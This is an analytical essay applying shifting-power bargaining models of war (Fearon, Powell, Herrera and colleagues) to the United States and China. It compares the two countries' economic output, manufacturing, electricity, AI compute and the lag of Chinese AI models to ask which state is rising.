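# Who Is the Rising Power When the United States Gains in AI and China Gains in Economic Weight

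## How an expected shift in power can block a settlement

A power shift is a change in what two states could each get from the other by using force or pressure instead of negotiating. Political scientists have long linked such shifts to war, usually picturing an established state that watches a rival grow and has to decide whether to give way or strike while it still can. Since the mid-1990s, much of this work has used bargaining models, small mathematical games in which two states divide something both want and either can break off talks and fight. A shifting-power model is a bargaining model in which the states expect their relative strength to change over time. A state's bargaining power is the share of the disputed good it can obtain, given what each side would get if talks failed. The rising state is the one they expect to gain bargaining power, and the declining state is the one they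 expect to lose it.

The United States and China fit such a model badly today because the United States leads in frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time), while China is gaining in economic weight (output, manufacturing capacity and energy supply taken together). To work out which government should seek an agreement now and which should hold out for better terms, we first need to know what the theory implies for a simpler pair, with one state rising and the other declining.

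### Why two states should be able to settle

Two states could agree beforehand to whatever division they would reach by fighting, and save the lives and money lost in a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that any account of war between rational governments must therefore explain why the two sides could not reach a deal that both preferred, and not only what one side had to gain from fighting.

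Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and a good worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p and B takes all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A's war value, which is what it expects to get by fighting after subtracting the costs, is therefore p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. If the two instead agree on a split that gives A the share x, A prefers the split to war when x is more than p − a, and B prefers it when x is less than p + b. Both prefer any x between those two numbers to war, and such an x always exists because a and b are positive. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of fighting.

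In his example, two players can divide 100 dollars by agreement, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

If A becomes stronger, the whole range shifts in A's favour but does not get narrower. The level of power therefore affects how much each state gets but not whether they go to war. Two states can find a deal whether they are equal or very unequal in power. The costs a and b are relative to the stakes, so they are large when two states have little to win from each other, even if a war would do little damage.

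The result rests on assumptions that Fearon considers mild. Both governments accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither likes gambling for its own sake. Finally, the good is divisible, or one side can compensate the other with cash or with concessions elsewhere, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the theory does not require divisibility. If a holy site can go to only one side, the two could draw lots for it with odds of p and 1 − p, which gives each the same chance as a war would, without the destruction. The obstacle is that nothing obliges the loser of the draw to hand the site over.

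Fearon gives two main reasons why bargaining can fail. The first is a lack of information about the other side's strength. If each of the two players with the 100 dollars is certain of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and no split can give both that much. They could correct the error by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can trust what the other says. The second reason is the commitment problem. In the form that matters for shifting power, a deal fails because a state cannot make others believe that it will keep its promise once it is stronger.

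Powell doubts that incomplete information explains enough about why states fight. In the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always make the necessary concessions, however large, because peace avoids the losses of war. But in the 1930s Britain made one concession after another while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and grew readier to fight as it became surer of them. Incomplete information also seems a weak explanation for long civil wars. About a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, as Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. He calls focusing on commitment problems instead of information a research "bet", based on limited evidence.

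### A promise that will not survive the shift

Suppose now that the good yields a benefit worth 1 in every period, as a province yields taxes every year. A settlement is an agreement on how the two states will divide the good from that date onward, and no court enforces it. Both governments know that power will shift from the declining state to the rising state in the next period.

The declining state can fight now, while it is strong. Let D₁ be the value of doing so, counted over all periods because the winner decides how to divide the good from then on. To prevent the attack, the rising state must offer at least D₁ in peace. Today it can give away at most the full benefit of 1. It can promise any share of future benefits, but the declining state will believe only promises that the rising state will still want to keep. From tomorrow, the rising state can fight on better terms for a value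 of R₂, so it will never accept less than R₂. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 today plus whatever remains of the future benefits after it takes R₂.

If that falls short of D₁, no peaceful deal is possible. Write T for the value today of all the benefits there are to divide, and δ for the discount factor, which is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth now (δ equals 1 if waiting costs nothing). Bargaining breaks down when

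D₁ + δR₂ > T

An expected shift in power can block a settlement when the declining state's war value today and the rising state's discounted war value tomorrow add up to more than there is to divide. Each claim is reasonable alone, but the declining state's is based on its strength before the shift and the rising state's on its strength after it. A peaceful settlement would have to satisfy both.

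Powell analysed rising and declining states in his 1999 book, *In the Shadow of Power*. His 2006 article generalises the condition and shows that it also covers surprise attacks and quarrels over strategic territory, where a concession today makes the other side stronger tomorrow. He prefers an equivalent formulation, in which the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received its war value.

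Two small cases illustrate the condition. Both have two periods and no discounting, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from its start. The declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 in the first period to 0.2 in the second in one case, and from 0.6 to 0.5 in the other.

| | Fall from 0.8 to 0.2 | Fall from 0.6 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's value for war now | 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0 |
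| Rising state's value for war in the second period | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Most that the declining state can expect from peace | 1 + (1 − 0.7) = 1.3 | 1 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.6 |
| The two war values together, out of a total of 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

With the steep fall, the declining state expects 0.1 more from war than from the best peace it can count on. Yet both governments would prefer some divisions to war. If the declining state received 0.75 in each period, it would collect 1.5 instead of 1.4, and the rising state would collect 0.5 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from a war today. But both sides know before they sign that the rising state will demand a new division in the second period, when it would hold 0.25 and could get 0.7 by fighting.

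The rising state would have to hand over 1.1 in the first period but has only 1, so a lender could make the deal possible by supplying the missing 0.1. Powell points out more generally that the problem eases with anything that raises the amount a state can hand over or credibly promise, such as access to capital markets or foreign aid.

The gentler decline leaves room for a settlement, because war is worth 1.0 to the declining state and peace could be worth as much as 1.6. The declining state makes some concessions in the second period, and neither side fights. The theory expects slow shifts in power to produce a series of concessions that keep pace with the change in strength.

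A two-period model makes peace look easier than it is, though, because today's benefit is half the total, and conceding it can make up for a large loss of power. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3, war is worth 1.0 to it over two periods and the best peace is worth 1.4. If the good lasts seven periods and the weakness is permanent, war is worth 3.5 and the best peace only 3.4. The longer the horizon, the less a single generous concession matters, until the outcome depends on whether the fall in the chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined cost of war per period, which is 0.2 here.

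The figures also overstate the appeal of peace, because they assign the declining state everything above the rising state's war value. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival barely willing to accept them. With the steep fall, the declining state could then expect at most 1.1, not 1.3.

The speed of the shift matters because a declining state compares fighting now with fighting at the next opportunity. A fall of 0.6 spread in small steps over a generation may never violate the condition, but the same fall within a year or two may.

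### Who wants to sign early

Suppose an outside authority could enforce an agreement. In the steep-fall case, a settlement signed in the first period would give the declining state between 0.7 and 0.9 of the good. A settlement signed one period later would give it between 0.1 and 0.3. A one-period delay moves about 0.6 of the good from the declining state to the rising one. So the declining state wants a binding settlement early, on terms that reflect its present strength, while the rising state would rather delay, or sign a short-term agreement and renegotiate later.

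The rising state gains by waiting only if its rival lets it wait. Where the condition for breakdown holds, the declining state attacks at once and the rising state ends up with 0.2. The rising state would then give up a good deal to be able to make a binding commitment. Fearon notes that it can even have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. He reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory let others gain some too so that they had less cause to attack it.

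The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux shows that shifts in power never lead to war in a model where both sides know everything relevant and can bargain over what determines their power. States do sometimes bargain this way, by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning armament programmes. The commitment problem can still block a settlement, but anyone who predicts that it will has to explain why the rising state cannot trade away part of its future strength, or why too much would be lost by doing so. Chadefaux's possible explanations are third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of exchanging one form of power for another.

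Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to set terms. In the model, the distrust comes from the situation, and it arises even when neither government is aggressive, both understand each other perfectly, and both would like to avoid the damage of war.

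The outbreak of war in 1914 shows this logic and its limits. German leaders saw Russian military power growing and feared what would follow. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian leaders doubted that their empire could withstand the strain at home. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once stronger it would have had every reason to break the promise, and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise was hardly worth making. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more careful. At the start of the July crisis Berlin seems to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the preventive motive probably did not produce the war by itself, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

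### What can stand in for war

The condition also applies outside military conflict. D₁ and R₂ are whatever each side can secure for itself through some costly use of power, and Powell shows that the same inequality appears in models of quite different conflicts. Suppose a poor majority governs a country and a rich elite could mount a coup during a recession. The majority would promise low taxes to prevent the coup. But when the economy recovers, the threat fades and the majority will raise taxes again, so the elite stages the coup during the recession. Similarly, a political party that expects to lose office may write a rigid and wasteful policy into law, because a flexible one would leave the choices to its opponents. Economists know the underlying puzzle from strikes, which cost both the firm and the workers money that they could have shared.

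This generality matters for two nuclear-armed states, whose rivalry may break down in many ways short of open war. A trade embargo or a campaign of sabotage can take the place of war in the model if it destroys something the two sides could have divided and secures a larger share for the state that uses it. Embargoes usually meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because the winner of a war in Fearon's model decides the issue for all later periods, whereas an embargo causes a delay of uncertain length, and the target can look for ways around it. This reduces what the declining state can gain by acting now.

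Low losses from conflict have the opposite effect. The bargaining surplus consists of the losses the two sides avoid by not fighting. If the alternative to a deal is an export ban instead of a world war, the surplus is small, and a modest shift in power is enough to exceed it. This reasoning suggests that rivals will enter less damaging forms of conflict over shifts in power that would never drive them to war.

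### How well the theory fits the record

This theory is hard to test because it concerns what leaders expect, while the data record what happened. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found, as the theory predicts, that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it.

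Expected shifts in power have a small effect, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in conflict between states. Two simpler measures, high rates of economic growth and of military spending, also explain little of the variation in when wars begin, even after researchers control for type of government and other factors. Some famous shifts ended without war. Britain gave up major interests in the Western Hemisphere in the nineteenth century, just when American power was growing fastest, and Japan grew rapidly in the 1980s.

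A figure under 1 percent is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds. Wars are rare, so almost nothing explains much of their variation, and the condition implies that most shifts should pass peacefully. A statistical test across all pairs of states mixes many gentle falls, like the one from 0.6 to 0.5, with a few steep ones. But if only the large shifts are dangerous, the theory is hard to use for prediction, because nobody can measure the bargaining surplus of two real states precisely enough to say in advance which shifts are large enough.

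Part of what the broad tests miss may be who already holds the disputed good. Bell (2017), in *Power, territory, and interstate conflict*, argues that gains in power make conflict more likely when the weaker state controls a contested territory and the gains go to the state without it. This fits the bargaining logic, because a growing state that already has what it wants has few new demands to make.

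Powell is cautious about how much the mechanism explains. The models are too general for anyone to fill in realistic numbers, and the condition seems to require a very large shift. He finds that suspicious because a declining state can usually offset part of its loss by moving money from civilian uses to arms. The strongest statistical support he cites comes from American state politics rather than relations between countries. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo found evidence that parties which expect to lose the legislature lock in their policies, for example by giving the governor a veto over single budget items. A single election can suddenly transfer control of a legislature, but Powell points out that the sources of such a sudden change are much less clear where institutions are weak.

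Powell sees one way that power between two rivals could shift quickly, which is for a third party to change sides. James Fearon and David Laitin examined 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that had started since 1945, and found that changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the war. Powell still calls the empirical importance of shifting power "an open question". The logic is sound and the statistical link is in the direction the theory predicts, but neither is enough for a confident forecast about any particular pair of states.

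### One number that moves one way

In all of these calculations, power is a single number, the chance of winning, and both governments know which way it will move. In Fearon's simplest case, it rises once in favour of one state and then stays constant. Some later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* (Debs and Monteiro) treats the shift as the result of an investment that a state chooses to make, and *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2022) allows power to have more than one dimension. The standard advice that the declining state should settle early and the rising state should wait still depends on a single measure of power that moves in a known direction.

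The United States and China do not fit that assumption. If bargaining power comes mainly from frontier AI, a growing American lead would make the United States the rising state, and Washington should be the one to delay a settlement. If it comes mainly from economic weight, the roles are reversed. If both sources count, each government has one trend in its favour and one against it, so anyone applying the condition for breakdown must first decide which state's war value to use for D₁ and which for R₂.

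## Which country is rising, measure by measure

People call a country "rising" for different reasons. It may have more than it used to, such as a larger economy or better AI models. It may be growing faster than its rival. Or both governments may expect it to get better terms from the other in the future than it could today. The United States and China are each rising in at least one of these senses, so it is easy to apply the bargaining theory's labels to the wrong country.

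### What counts as rising in a shifting-power model

In the model, a state is rising only if its bargaining power is expected to grow. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war has climbed from 0.2 to 0.5 over twenty years, and both governments expect it to stay there. That state is no longer rising, though newspapers would call it a rising power. The two sides can settle this year or next on the same terms, so neither gains by delay. A state whose chance has been 0.5 for twenty years and will be 0.7 next year is rising, even though it has no record of growth.

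Faster growth is also a poor guide to which country is rising. Suppose one country produces 100 and grows by 2 percent, while its rival produces 20 and grows by 5 percent. A year later they produce 102 and 21. The smaller country's share of their joint output has risen from 16.7 to 17.1 percent, but the gap between them has also grown, from 80 to 81. The smaller country has gained bargaining power if the outcome of a conflict depends on shares, but not if it depends on absolute differences. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled both cases, and nobody knows which fits two nuclear-armed states better.

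Past figures therefore matter only as evidence for a forecast, which is how Bell and Johnson used them. A trend matters little if it will soon stop, and a country can be the rising state because of data centers or power stations it has not finished building.

### Overtaking in power transition theory

An older theory, power transition theory, gives much more importance to size. A. F. K. Organski set it out in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). They picture world politics as a hierarchy under one dominant state, which shaped the rules and benefits from them. Countries gain power mainly by industrialising, so a populous latecomer can catch up without conquest or new allies. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the rules draws level with the dominant state and overtakes it. Later researchers in this tradition usually treat two states as level when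 the challenger has 80 to 120 percent of the dominant state's resources.

Organski and Kugler used national output to measure those resources. Among the leading powers between 1860 and 1975, they found major wars only where one contender was overtaking another, and in only about half of those cases. They had about twenty cases in all, so the result is suggestive at best.

Overtaking has no special role in the bargaining theory. The bargaining range in Fearon's model has the same width whatever the balance of power, so a shift in a state's probability of winning a war from 0.1 to 0.3 is as dangerous as one from 0.4 to 0.6, although only the second carries the state past its rival. In Organski and Kugler's theory of power transition, the dissatisfied challenger starts the war, while in a shifting-power model the declining state does. Power transition theory also holds that a challenger content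 with the rules poses little danger, whereas in the bargaining model any state that becomes stronger will ask for more.

### Output at two exchange rates

Both theories require some measure of size. The most common is gross domestic product (GDP), and which country leads depends on how it is converted into dollars. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's GDP at about 30.6 trillion dollars for the United States and about 19.4 trillion for China, at market exchange rates. That puts China at 63 percent of the American level, up from about 61 percent in 2015 but down from roughly three quarters in 2021. At purchasing power parity, which values what both countries produce at common prices, the Fund's estimate for China was about 41 trillion dollars, a third more than for the United States. On that measure the two economies were about the same size in the mid-2010s.

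The two methods disagree because many things that are not traded internationally, such as haircuts, building work or a soldier's service, cost far less in China. Converting at the market rate values a Chinese haircut at its low local price, while purchasing power parity values it the same as an American one.

Between 2021 and 2025, China's output measured in dollars fell well behind that of the United States, even though, according to official figures, the quantity of goods and services China produced grew about twice as fast. This happened because US prices rose by about a sixth while Chinese prices hardly rose, and the yuan lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar.

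Purchasing power parity is the better guide to what a government can buy at home, such as ships, roads and soldiers' time. Market exchange rates are better for goods it has to import, such as oil or advanced chips, and for loans and aid to other countries.

The choice between purchasing power parity and market exchange rates is awkward for power transition theory, which considers war most likely when the rising country has between 80 and 120 percent of the leading country's power. At purchasing power parity, China's GDP reached 80 percent of the American level around 2010 and passed 120 percent around 2020 without a war. At market rates, it came close to 80 percent in 2021 and has since fallen further below it.

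### Factories, electricity and latent power

China's position in manufacturing is stronger than its GDP would suggest. In World Bank data, China accounted for about 28 percent of world manufacturing value added in 2024 and the United States about 17 percent. Value added is what remains of a factory's sales after it has paid for materials and parts. China's share rose from under 10 percent in the mid-2000s to about 26 percent in 2015, and has grown only slightly since. The American share was about the same in 2015 as in 2024. Because these shares are measured in dollars, falling prices for Chinese goods hold down China's share even when its factories ship more. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization projected in 2024 that China would account for 45 percent of world industrial production by 2030, up from 6 percent in 2000.

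The gap in electricity is wider and has been growing faster. According to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026), China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025. That was about a third of world output and 2.4 times American output. In 2015 China generated about 5.8 trillion, roughly 1.4 times the American figure, and American generation has barely grown since.

China's lead is even larger in new generating capacity. In *America and China*, an essay on the two countries' strengths in AI, Dan Wang (2026) reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts since 2020 and the United States roughly 200. He also reports that China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none. The ten-to-one ratio overstates the difference in usable power because much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which run at full output only part of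 the time.

Yew and Wen report that China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. That is more than the European Union's total capacity. However, it averages 300 gigawatts a year, and China added more than 450 gigawatts in 2025, over three times France's total capacity, so the plan implies a slowdown. China may exceed the plan, because its energy targets tend to be low. It reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity in 2024.

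Much of this is latent power, resources that could be turned into usable strength but have not been yet. The political scientist John Mearsheimer uses the term for the wealth and population from which a state can build armed forces. A shipyard that builds container ships is latent naval power, and surplus electricity is latent compute (the specialised chips and data centers used to train and run AI models). The electricity becomes actual compute only when there are chips for it to power. Wang regards the shortage of chips as China's one giant constraint, and once thought that China would have almost every other advantage if it could overcome the shortage.

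Latent power matters in a shifting-power model in two ways. It adds to a state's war value today if the war would last long enough for factories to convert to military production, but adds hardly anything if the war would be over in weeks. A state with large unused resources may also be much stronger later, but it counts as a rising state only if both governments expect it to convert those resources into military power.

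### Two indexes that name different leaders

Political scientists have tried to combine such figures into one number. The Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War research project, averages a state's share of the world total on six measures: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. China overtook the United States on this index in the 1990s. In 2016, the last year in the data, China's average share was a little over a fifth, and that of the United States was roughly an eighth to a seventh.

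Four of the six components mainly reflect how many people a country has or how much heavy industry it runs. By such standards, China should have been a match for Britain in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars. Michael Beckley used that case in *The Power of Nations* (2018) to argue that gross size is a misleading measure of power. A large, poor population produces a lot but consumes most of it, and a government has to feed, police and protect its people before it can spend anything on competing with other countries. Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head as a rough measure of what is left over. He found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP or the composite index.

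If r is China's GDP as a fraction of American GDP, China's score on this measure as a fraction of the American score is r² times the American population divided by the Chinese population. The United States has about 24 percent as many people as China, so at market exchange rates China's score in 2025 is 0.63² × 0.24, or about 10 percent of the American score, compared with about 9 percent in 2015 and 13 percent in 2021. At purchasing power parity, it rises from about 23 percent in 2015 to about 44 percent in 2025.

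The United States is far ahead on Beckley's measure with either exchange rate, but which country has been gaining depends on the rate used. Because the measure squares r, the ratio of China's economy to America's, it also magnifies currency swings. Between 2021 and 2025, r fell by about a sixth and China's relative score fell by about a quarter.

### Has China's growth peaked?

Hal Brands and Beckley argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China is a peaking power. They say the conditions behind its long boom are disappearing together. They expected China to lose about 70 million working-age people and gain about 130 million older people between 2020 and 2035. Debt has grown faster than output, each unit of growth takes more investment than before, and foreign governments are closing markets that were once open.

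Several later developments fit this account. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and the United Nations expects it to fall from about 1.42 billion in 2024 to 1.26 billion in 2050. House building has collapsed. Wang describes high unemployment and weak consumption in late 2026, with little going well in the economy apart from a surge in exports. China's main share index had fallen 12 percent since the start of the year, while the American market had risen about 10 percent.

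The economist Nicholas Lardy replied in *China Is Still Rising* (2024) that the ratio of Chinese to American GDP has fallen mostly because of American inflation and a weak yuan. Adjusted for inflation, China's economy grew by about 20 percent between 2019 and 2023 and the American economy by about 8 percent. Currencies can recover, and Lardy expected the ratio to start rising again. The United Nations projection implies that China's population will shrink by a little under half a percent a year, and its workforce by somewhat more. This slow decline lowers growth without reversing it.

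Much of the dispute depends on whether China's official growth figures are right. The official rate is about 5 percent a year, but the research firm Rhodium Group put growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 percent, no faster than American growth that year. If Rhodium is right, China has stopped catching up even in real terms. Electricity generation grew by about 6 percent a year over the past decade, which gives some support to the official figures. But electric cars and a shift towards energy-intensive industries would raise power use even in a slower economy.

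China's growth rate, which was above 10 percent for much of the 2000s, has certainly peaked. Its share of world output in dollars may have peaked too, but its physical production has not. For the bargaining theory, the only peak that would matter is in what China could obtain from the United States. Slower growth does not establish such a peak, because a country growing at 4 percent still gains on one growing at 2 percent.

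### How many months separate the best models

An AI lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of the other's, usually given in months. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months but does not explain how he arrived at that figure. Other estimates, based on test scores, range from about two to ten months.

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, or weights, while the best American models are proprietary. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to when the open-weight model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3, which the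 Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95 days behind, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when the next strong Chinese model appears, so figures from release days show China at its closest. Raschka also leaves out Chinese models with closed weights, and the comparison excludes both countries' unreleased models.

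The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI instead compares open-weight models with closed ones and finds that open-weight models lag by an average of four months. The gap is larger in computer security, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

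*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model handles new tasks.

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because of how the lag is calculated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. If American models scored 98 in January and 104 in May, a Chinese model that scores 100 in July is six months behind the American model just below it and two months behind the one just above it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and measure the distance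 between the curves.

The estimates agree that the United States is ahead in AI but disagree about whether it is pulling away. Through the summer and autumn of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models scored 6 percent below American ones in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent below over the previous year. By October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Franzen (2026) reported the same month, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes.

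A percentage shortfall can be misleading because it shrinks automatically as both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test. A single release can also change it suddenly. On November 9 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The average gap between open and closed models on that index in early 2026 was eight points, so this one release raised the record by more than half that gap. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had noted that new American systems might restore some of the lead, and that China had shown it could close such a gap quickly.

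Longer series also don't show clearly whether the gap is narrowing. Raschka's lags at release become shorter from one Chinese model to the next. In the analysis of 17 tests, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag of open models at three months, so its later figure of four suggests a slight widening. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need. Closed models are about 4.4 months ahead, but the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in just under a year. That projection is uncertain because it extends two trends a long way in a fast-changing series, and the lead has lasted each time it seemed about to disappear.

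The lead in months seems to have held, with swings in both directions. But scores on Epoch's index have been rising faster since late 2024, so a half-year lead can now mean a larger difference in ability than it did before.

The gap might also look different if China had to rely on its own resources. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with American models for distillation. A follower that learns from the leader's products can stay close as long as the leader keeps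 releasing them, but this does not show that it could overtake the leader.

### Compute and the use of AI

The American lead is growing most clearly in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which matches Wang's ratio of roughly seven to one. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the world's chips but only about 10 percent of their total performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. The average chip in China has a little over half the performance of the average chip worldwide.

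The compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60 percent of all compute ever installed is less than a year old, so a country's share of new chips soon becomes its share of the total.

Epoch bases its estimates on customs records and the fact that Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so they are probably less reliable for chips that China makes and packages itself. A chip's location also doesn't always show who uses it, since Chinese companies rent or smuggle chips they cannot buy. Neither problem seems large enough to close a gap of seven to one.

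The United States also leads in private investment in AI. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts that investment in 2025 at 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China. The figures exclude Chinese state funding. But American companies produced only 50 notable models that year, compared with China's 30, and China's total had doubled from 15.

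It is harder to establish which country uses AI more. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects conflicting surveys. One from 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, the figures were 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. At those rates, China still has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States.

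In 2015, China and the United States each had roughly a quarter of a million factory robots in operation. By 2024, China had 2,027,200 and the United States had 393,700. A robot arm can repeat a programmed movement without any AI, so these counts are better evidence of where AI could be used in production than of where it already is. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the United States Congress on China, argues that China's open models and its manufacturing base strengthen each other, because free models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics and robots.

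### Leading is different from rising

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) rates the present advantage and the direction of change separately in its scorecard. It reports a meaningful American lead overall, clearest in hardware, but says China is gaining in the areas that are hardest to reverse. These ratings are the bank's qualitative judgments. The table below uses the figures above to make the same distinction.

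| Measure | State ahead now | Earlier position | State that has been rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | United States (China at 63% of its level) | China at 61% in 2015 and about 75% in 2021 | China until 2021, the United States since |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | China, by a third | About level in 2015 | China |
| Share of world manufacturing | China (28% against 17%) | 26% against 17% in 2015 | China, slowly |
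| Electricity generation | China (2.4 times the American output) | 1.4 times in 2015 | China |
| Composite Index of National Capability | China, in 2016 | China ahead since the 1990s | China until 2016, no data since |
| GDP × GDP per head, market rates | United States (China at 10%) | China at 9% in 2015 and 13% in 2021 | China until 2021, the United States since |
| GDP × GDP per head, purchasing power parity | United States (China at 44%) | China at 23% in 2015 | China |
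| Best AI models | United States, by about 2 to 10 months | 7 months on average, 2023 to 2025 | Neither |
| AI compute | United States (72% of additions since 2022, against 10%) | American share of additions 78% in early 2026 | United States |
| Factory robots | China (5 times as many) | About level in 2015 | China |
| Use of AI by firms and workers | Surveys disagree | No consistent series | Unclear |

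The last column shows past trends, some of which are more reliable for forecasting than others. Power stations and data centers take years to build, so much of what each country will have in 2028 is already under construction or on order. The trend in GDP at market rates could reverse within a year if the yuan recovered. The AI lead is the least predictable, since one model release can change it by months.

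The American lead in AI models has been roughly steady, which gives Washington no reason to wait, even though those models are why the United States is usually called the rising state. The argument that time favours Washington has to rest on compute, and on the expectation that more compute will eventually produce a larger lead in models. So far, the American advantage in chips has grown while the gap between models has stayed about the same.

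## A bargaining model with two opposite trends

A model with only one kind of power does not fit crossed trends, in which two rivals each gain on the other in a different source of power. The closest published alternative separates what a state can take by force from what it receives in peace.

### Two kinds of power

In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera and colleagues give each state a share of military power, which is its chance of winning a war, and a share of political power, which is what existing institutions give it in peacetime, for instance because it sets the agenda or holds a veto. Institutions change slowly, so a militarily strong state can still receive little in negotiations.

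State A has military share m and political share p. In peace, A receives p. If it fights, it wins everything with probability m, and each side loses c. A does better by attacking when m − c is more than p, which means c is less than m − p. The value of c is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and both states see it before they decide. The probability of war is therefore m − p, which the paper calls the mismatch.

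In the model, a state that has a 60 percent chance of winning a war but receives 40 percent of the benefits in peace has a 20 percent chance of attacking. Its rival never attacks, because it already receives more than it could expect to win. If two states are equally strong but one gets only 20 percent of the benefits, the chance of war is 30 percent. If one state has 90 percent of both the military strength and the benefits, neither has a reason to fight. War can therefore be more likely between equally strong states than between very unequal ones.

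These results cover a single period, in which neither state looks ahead. Adding a second period creates another motive for war. If the first war is indecisive, its winner gains some of both kinds of power and keeps the gains for the second period. A militarily stronger state may therefore attack even when m and p are equal, because it will probably win and increase its political share.

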